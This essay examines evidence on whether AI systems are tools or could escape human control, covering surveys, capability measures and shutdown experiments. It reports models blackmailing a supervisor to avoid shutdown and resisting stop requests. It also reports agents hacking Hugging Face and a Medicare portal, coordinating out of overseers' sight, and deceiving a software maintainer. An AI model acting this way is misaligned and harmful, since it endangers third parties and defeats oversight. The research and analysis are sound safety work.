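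Field concludes that experts divide into two camps, one that sees AI as a "controllable tool" and one that sees it as an "uncontrollable agent". These views are opposed, whereas in Lee's survey the views of the machine as a tool and as a thinking machine were independent. The results differ partly because "tool" has a different meaning in each. Lee used it for something useful, which may also be clever and alarming. Field's tool has no goals of its own, which almost by definition contradicts the other camp's view.

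The camps may also be less distinct than they sound. Field found that certain answers tend to go together, and he linked two statements when their correlation was at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25² ≈ 0.06), so many people could partly agree with both camps. The average answer to the statement about tools without goals was 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, almost exactly neutral.

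Only 21% of the experts said they knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Of those who knew it, 29% believed that future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of those who did not. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments, but it could equally be that people who are already worried seek them out. The group that knew the idea was also small, at about 23 of the 111 experts, and included some AI safety researchers.

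His own experiment is weak evidence against his explanation. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, three warning about AI or other technology and one an ordinary news article, then asked for the ratings again. Opinions barely changed. If people were sceptical mainly because they didn't know the arguments, reading one should have had more effect, though five minutes' reading may be too little to change intuitions formed over a career.

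Selection bias is a problem for any survey like this. Nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not reply, and those with strong views are more likely to respond. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one seventh, such as 1.29 and 4.71, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

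Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports similar complaints from researchers about a much larger survey by AI Impacts, in which half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more to AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part because some questions told people to assume that machines able to outperform humans at everything would eventually exist. Tim van Erven took part and regretted it because the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell ignored the invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking her to do more work, and suspects that such surveys attract junior people and people eager to give their opinions. Critics also pointed to the survey's funding from groups that campaign about the risk. Katja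 Grace, who co-led the survey, answered that it is worth knowing whether AI researchers share the concern and that at least one survey should include the question.

Finally, Dietterich doubts that most people who answer these questions carry out a careful risk analysis. If he is right, better wording and a better sample would show more accurately what experts feel, but would still provide very little information about what AI will do.

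### Arguing from past false alarms

Freethink, in an article first published on a website about old technology panics, uses history to argue against fears of a machine takeover. Butler's prophecy did not come true. Wiener said in 1960 that this time was different, but his prophecy did not come true either, and other people are now making the same claim.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how much the record of harmless machines should reassure us. Under this rule, if something has failed to happen on n occasions, and we know nothing else, the chance that it happens on the next is 1/(n + 2). For the railway, the car and the computer, n is 3, so the chance that the next machine takes over is one in five, which would reassure few people. It takes about a hundred harmless machines to bring the chance down to 1%. An objector could list that many by including machines like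 the wheelbarrow and the dishwasher, but the rule also assumes that every machine has the same chance of taking over, which looks doubtful for such a varied list.

What history suggests about an AI takeover depends on what AI is compared with. No earlier machine has taken over, but human beings, who could plan, make tools and coordinate better than the previous occupants, did. A locomotive cannot plan a journey, a car of 1915 could not find its own way home, and an office computer of 1960 could do only what a programmer had spelled out. These machines remained tools partly because they had none of the abilities that would have let them be anything else. Their record is therefore good evidence about future machines that also lack those abilities, which people who worry about takeover have never disputed.

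Some of the alarms were wrong, like the fear of railway delirium, if anyone ever held it, and others were early. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Samuel, who was no alarmist, told Burck in 1964 that in twenty years or so businessmen might be discussing problems with computers almost as they do with colleagues, and it took nearly sixty. In 1980 both forecasts looked foolish, because an early prediction looks the same as a wrong one until the event happens.

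Another problem with the historical record is that only survivors can keep it. Suppose that ten earlier machines had each had a 10% chance of taking over the world and wiping out their makers. The chance of surviving all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and historians would exist only in those cases, where they would see a perfect record and feel safe. Philosophers disagree about how far survivors may treat their own survival as evidence of low risk, but survivors can hardly treat it as they would treat the survival of strangers.

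This matters less for takeover than for extinction, because people can survive a takeover and report it. Mexicans, for example, wrote accounts of the Spanish conquest in their own language. If railways had seized power in 1850, someone would probably have recorded it. The absence of such reports is therefore evidence against any sudden seizure that left people free to write. It is weaker evidence against gradual displacement, which the people living through it might describe as progress.

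People feared the railway, which was fairly safe, and underestimated the danger of the car, which has killed tens of millions. If people fear most new machines whether or not they are dangerous, then their fear is poor evidence of danger, and public anxiety about AI is not a good reason to worry about it. But fear is equally poor evidence that a machine is safe, so the sensible response to it is to check whether the machine is dangerous.

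## Experiments: whether AI systems act only as directed

If machines only carry out human purposes, an AI system should do what people tell it and stop when they tell it to stop. Researchers can test this by giving a system a task and then an order that interferes with the task. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, criticise much of this research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They distinguish capability, what a system is able to do, from propensity, what it tends to do without instruction. A system might have one without the other, for example by knowing how to avoid shutdown but never trying, and a deliberate takeover would need both.

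### How long a task a model can complete

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes a typical time from those who succeed. It then runs models on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, roughly

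P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the formula gives ½. If b were 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours would succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the model spends on it.

METR's estimates of the horizon rose from under four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find where a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and few of its tasks would take a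 person several days.

The shorter estimates have also changed. When METR (2026) revised its pool of tasks in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In March a correction cut recent values by up to 20%. These changes cast little doubt on a rise from minutes to many hours, but they make precise forecasts from the curve look unwise.

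Users make fewer of the decisions when a model can complete longer tasks, though this doesn't give the model a purpose of its own. Someone who asks for ten minutes' worth of programming can read every line, but handing over two days' worth puts them closer to the position of the fleet owner, who chose the goal and not the route. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of 19 studies, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) add that success at programming doesn't show the same ability in very different work, such as manipulating people.

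### Whether a model could copy itself

A model that could copy itself onto other computers would depend less on the company that runs it. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published 86 tasks that test the skills this would take: getting money and computing power, obtaining the model's own weights, running them somewhere else and keeping them running. The best of the five models it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups.

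That score is generous, because it counts a task as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeded in 7% of its attempts would have about an even chance of being credited with the task (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). The tasks also test the skills separately. If a model got through each of four stages 60% of the time, and the stages were independent, it would get through all four only about 13% of the time. It could try again, but outside a test somebody might notice the first attempt.

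The institute concluded that these models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves. In December 2025 it reported that two leading models had passed 60% on its replication tests. It still thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and it had seen no model try spontaneously.

Of two earlier studies of self-replication, the one by Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reached the more alarming conclusion. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence as speculative because the two studies point in opposite directions and neither showed a model copying itself and surviving without human help through a realistic series of obstacles. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) has since reported that models can copy themselves and hack autonomously. It distinguishes people releasing such an agent on purpose from an agent copying itself on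 its own initiative.

An agent that somebody releases on purpose is still a vehicle in the sense that a person chose its goal, though that person may be unable to call it back. A model that copied itself would no longer depend on a single owner who could switch it off, but the copy would still run on chips that people made and electricity that people supply. It would therefore be far from the self-sufficiency that Cotra and Lee disagree about.

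### The blackmail experiment

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to the emails of a fictional company. The model could work out from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic's researchers tested 16 models from several companies in scenarios of this kind, varying whether the model faced replacement and whether its goal conflicted with the company's plans. In one version, the model had no explicit goal and was told that its replacement would have exactly the same priorities. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. In their written reasoning, they mostly argued that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Some doubted the claim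 about the replacement, and some stated outright that self-preservation was critical.

This is a problem for the claim that machines have no will, because nobody had given these models a task that the shutdown would interrupt. But Summerfield and colleagues point out that, by the researchers' own account, the scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off ways of meeting the goal other than blackmail. Uuk and colleagues add that a model with only one option may be solving the puzzle it was given rather than trying to preserve itself, and that the study didn't look for less obvious kinds of self-preservation, such as gathering resources in advance. They rate the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence rather than the likelihood of the behaviour.

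Models in 2025 could produce blackmail that nobody had asked for. The experiment is weak evidence of how often they would have done so in an ordinary office, where an employee under threat can usually complain to a manager.

### Shutting down in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in 2025. It asked thirteen models to work through a list of maths problems and told each one, partway through, that asking for the next problem would shut it down. According to Thorstad, a model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

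Palisade then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when Palisade told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were unsure which instruction mattered more. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a stricter rule under which anything except going straight ahead to the shutdown counted as a failure. They ran each version 1,000 times:

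| What the instructions said about shutdown | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before the maths, and here is how to comply | 100% |

Gemini still complied 100% of the time when it was told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, a situation in which a survival instinct should appear. The clearer instructions also raised compliance to 100% for o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. When the shutdown came only after the model had finished the maths, all three models complied every time, even with the original wording.

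Palisade had also tried clearer wording, which did not completely remove the resistance. The DeepMind researchers ran Palisade's wording in their own test and found it less effective than theirs. They took this as further evidence that behaviour depends heavily on the exact wording, and they did not claim that their own would work everywhere.

Someone who worries about takeover can accept nearly all of this, because instrumental convergence does not require a survival instinct. A model that avoids shutdown so that it can finish its maths is behaving like the robot that has to fetch the coffee. The DeepMind result matters more for how to prevent this behaviour. If one sentence in the instructions is enough to make the model put shutdown first, the owner still has control, provided that somebody foresaw the conflict and wrote the sentence.

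Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer much about catastrophes from Palisade's test. It was one study of one task, nothing harmful was at stake, and most of the resistance came from Grok 4. But Grok 4 stood out only in the runs where Palisade had told the models to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

### Stop requests during ordinary work

The models in those tests are now more than a year old. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven models, most of them from this year. The researchers inserted a request to stop into records of AI agents partway through programming work, and observed what the model did next. Two sets of records came from standard programming tests and a third from real developers' sessions. Each set had 50 tasks, and each task was tested with six wordings of the request at ten positions,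 for a total of 63,000 trials across the seven models.

In the main trials, a model could check a signature to find out whether the request really came from its operator. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on one programming test, 3.6% on the other, called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. Biyani and colleagues also ran the two programming tests without any signature, and separately hid fake stop requests in files that the models read while they worked, where the right response was to carry on. On Terminal-Bench the results were:

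| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped by a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

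Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the shutdown requests when anybody could have sent them, and none when it could check who the sender was. A security guard who ignores orders from strangers is not disobeying his employer, so some of what looks like resistance to shutdown is probably caution about who is asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks obedient in the second column, but it would have stopped for almost anyone.

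Caution doesn't explain all the failures, since 60.8% of those in the developers' sessions came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 confirmed one request and then put off stopping because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Biyani and colleagues also count some harmless mistakes as failures. In 18.5% of the failures in those sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

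Even the low rates would matter with enough copies. If a company told a million copies of a model to stop and 0.3% carried on, 3,000 would still be working. The company could ask again or cut the power, so this would be a nuisance rather than a takeover, unless the remaining copies did something in the meantime that made them harder to stop.

A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Two other models, acting as judges, gave the programming tests average scores of about 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1 for how likely they were to be evaluations. The developers' sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the judges gave to records of real use, which makes the low failure rate in those sessions more reassuring. But Biyani and colleagues acknowledge a larger limitation, which is that an agent would count as perfectly obedient if it persuaded its operator never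 to ask it to stop.

### Apes and actors

Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming AI is repeating the mistakes of the 1970s, when several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. People were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded everything that passed between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues say that the AI research relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models as if they had beliefs and desires.

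One good control suggested for the shutdown tests is to tell a model to recommend one dessert, then mention that another is better. If the model wavers, it is behaving much like a model that wavers between doing maths and shutting down, though nobody would consider it a threat to humanity. This fits what DeepMind found. Wavering about shutdown is still a concern, because the model might not stop.

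Later work has answered some of these criticisms. Biyani and colleagues made a proper comparison by running trials with and without a signature. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another, in which a model compares the same two systems three times: as the system in use, as its possible replacement, and as a neutral judge. Since the figures stay the same, any change in the model's verdict must come from the change in role.

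In the most interesting criticism, Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an accomplished actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. On this reading, the blackmailing models recognised a familiar kind of story and played the machine's part in it. Anthropic now says something similar about its own model. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company mainly blames internet text that shows AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. The training text very probably includes Butler's chapters on the machines.

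*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reviews the blackmail tests and Anthropic's changes to training. According to The Next Web (2026), the company wrote new stories in which AI characters in similar trouble behave well and explain why, and every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail test. This result is consistent with the role-play reading, but the training could have worked for another reason, and stories so similar to the test may teach a model little about other situations. Anthropic later searched a wider range of simulated workplaces and still found agents altering records and hiding a change to some code.

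Some older evidence also suggests that stories are not the whole explanation. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human ratings of their answers, a stage that comes after a model has read the stories. The models were answering a questionnaire, though, and stating a preference is very different from acting on it.

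If the role-play reading is entirely right, it supports the vehicle objection on one point, because a purpose copied from novels is a derived purpose. But the objection also depends on the claim that machines do what people direct, and nobody directed the blackmail. The novelists didn't, and the researchers only created a situation that encouraged it. Role-played blackmail can also harm a real person if the model has access to a real email account, whether or not anything behind the message intended harm.

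The actor comparison does support the objection in another way. A takeover would take many steps over a long time, and a role that disappears when someone rewrites one sentence of the instructions is a poor basis for it. A human conspirator keeps his purpose when he changes jobs. However, a million copies of a model given the same instructions would probably all play the same role.

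## Observation: what AI systems have done in real use

The best-documented ordinary use of AI agents is inside the companies that build them. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how much people still direct that work.

### Who directs the research

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue and whether to deploy a system. For each day a person in its research organisation works, agents work just over three days. The agents write code, fix faults and monitor experiments, and very little of their output is high-level planning.

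AI systems also often need human help. In OpenAI's measurements over six months, which it calls preliminary, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and an intervention could presumably be anything from a short hint to rescuing a failing task.

In a September post, Anthropic tried to measure how much of its AI research and development is directed by its model Claude. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Claude still does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic cautions that its own models made the ratings. If they rated generously, the 26% could be much too high, but that would not easily explain such a steep rise.

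In most of this work, as with the self-driving taxi, a person sets the goal and the agent decides how to reach it. People also show small signs of dependence on agents. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them to work on other improvements. That is probably a good use of its time, but the managers in the earlier example began to lose their skills in the same way.

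Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. The evidence therefore has to come from inside AI companies, and outsiders mostly have to take it on trust.

Three cases from the summer of 2026 fit the tool description much less well. All three began as tests, but the agents acted on the live internet and affected organisations that were not involved.

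### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a given program through a given weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the instructions, any other route would fail, so OpenAI had chosen both the goal and part of the route.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that got stuck started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave one another messages. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among those 198.

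Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on its servers and obtained credentials and some private data.

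The agents' motive was narrow. They had worked out how to produce the right answers within hours, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so they could have handed in their answers and left Hugging Face alone. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 66 in gaining infrastructure or credentials more broadly. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators had no time to check them closely. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

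Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

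People regained control late, and partly by luck. An OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in July did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that this was one of several warning signs the company missed or failed to act on. The repairs for the July problem happened to erase the agents' message board, but the agents built another within days.

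On 11 July one agent found a way into Hugging Face, and within hours the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. Wiener's fear that people would understand a machine too late to stop it fits that day much better than it fits his example of a bottle factory. Early the next morning a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Agents then spent several days breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, until a security alert on 19 July led the company's staff to begin stopping the tests. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the main model involved.

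OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company improved the monitoring using what it learned from the break-in.

### The British test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller case in the same month. It gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to find out the most that the models could do.

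In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that nobody had asked for, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single long effort by one agent, so the total makes the behaviour sound more widespread than it was.

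That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It made up several people and posed as them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

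AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its challenge, and that the deception was a by-product. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to think that the challenge had no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake cannot fully explain the misbehaviour. No one had told the agents what they must not do online. The maintainer was a real person, but AISI is still unsure how far the agents knew that the people they were dealing with were real. If an agent thought it was deceiving characters in an exercise, its conduct is weaker evidence of what it would do to people it knew were real.

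The behaviour began on 25 July. General security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and the institute ended every run within an hour. The alert came from general monitoring because nobody had set up a system to watch the agents as they worked.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case may be the most worrying of the three, because nobody had asked for any hacking. In an internal test, OpenAI gave an agent a research question about public spending on medicines. On 18 June, a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, denied the agent some of the information it requested. The agent got round the restriction, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. What it wrote there is not public.

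The files it accessed contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, but no individual's records. The evidence about motive comes mainly from OpenAI, which told ITPro, in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, that its models were trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend". That is plausible, since it is hard to think of another use an agent would have for statistics on medicines.

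The agent wasn't stopped because nobody noticed it at the time. OpenAI found the episode 54 days later, on 11 August, while searching its records for misbehaviour, and told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said an investigation would also cover why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. A taskforce is considering whether anyone broke the law. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) has since covered emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra as well.

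### How far the agents were vehicles

A defender of the vehicle objection can point out that people set the goal in every case, and that the agents were pursuing that goal, or a good score for reaching it, when they did the damage. The investigators describe no agent that tried to hold on to power after its task was over. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, some agents noted that their credentials no longer worked and decided to wait.

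Some even did the opposite of what the blackmailing models did in the laboratory, and volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances or end their own runs, because the results would help the others. "We should obey collective," one of them reasoned. That counts against a survival instinct, but it is not very comforting, because a group whose members will sacrifice themselves and hand over their notes first is harder to stop than a single agent trying to preserve itself.

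The objection has more trouble accounting for the means the systems used. A passenger who lets a taxi choose the roads has not given it permission to drive through a stranger's garden. AISI could blame itself for giving no instructions about conduct online, but OpenAI had told the ExploitGym agents which approach to take, and they knowingly departed from it.

The agents also took directions from one another. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agent that waited for "GO" was obeying a machine. Samuel would call these intentions subsidiary, because they all derived from a test that people had set. But the chain of instructions had grown so long that the people who started it did not know it existed. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is roughly what instrumental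 convergence predicts, though on a small scale and for a minor purpose.

The episode is also relevant to Karnofsky's assumption that copies of an AI system would work together. The agents cooperated across different tasks, with hardly any free-riding. The circumstances were unusually favorable to cooperation, since about 95% of the agents ran on the same model, OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in other settings, and they were all trying to fool the same scorer. But they also overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

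People did discard machines that failed to serve them, but after the damage was done. OpenAI locked away the main model and paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In August it also restricted work on Astra, a more capable model. According to OpenAI, the computing power given to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but other models took up about 85% of what that freed.

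### What the reports cannot show

None of these cases gives a rate for ordinary use, such as an assistant booking flights. Seven hundred attackers out of tens of thousands of agents is a few per cent at most, but over 90% of the agents already established on the message board joined in. OpenAI later found that its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. This is encouraging, but the company ran the test itself, and even the reduced tendency can still matter across millions of users.

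The cases also lack comparisons. Impossible tasks, missing safeguards, huge budgets and the presence of other agents all occurred together at OpenAI, so the record alone cannot separate their effects. It also cannot show what the agents would have done with a real chance of lasting power, because they never had one.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look at only about a week in July. That left out the earlier message boards and the later break-in at OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They had far too many records to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR admits it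 cannot rule out that the model lied.

Companies might understate such events to avoid blame or exaggerate them to advertise their products' power. Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, according to Out-Law. That seems unlikely, because the breach has put OpenAI under investigation in Australia and AISI has no model to sell. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, instead called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence.

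METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count includes only incidents that someone found, and OpenAI found the Medicare case because it went looking. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. They could repeat a case without the impossible tasks, or without the other agents, and see whether the behaviour stops. They could not do this in July because OpenAI had already closed off access to the main model.
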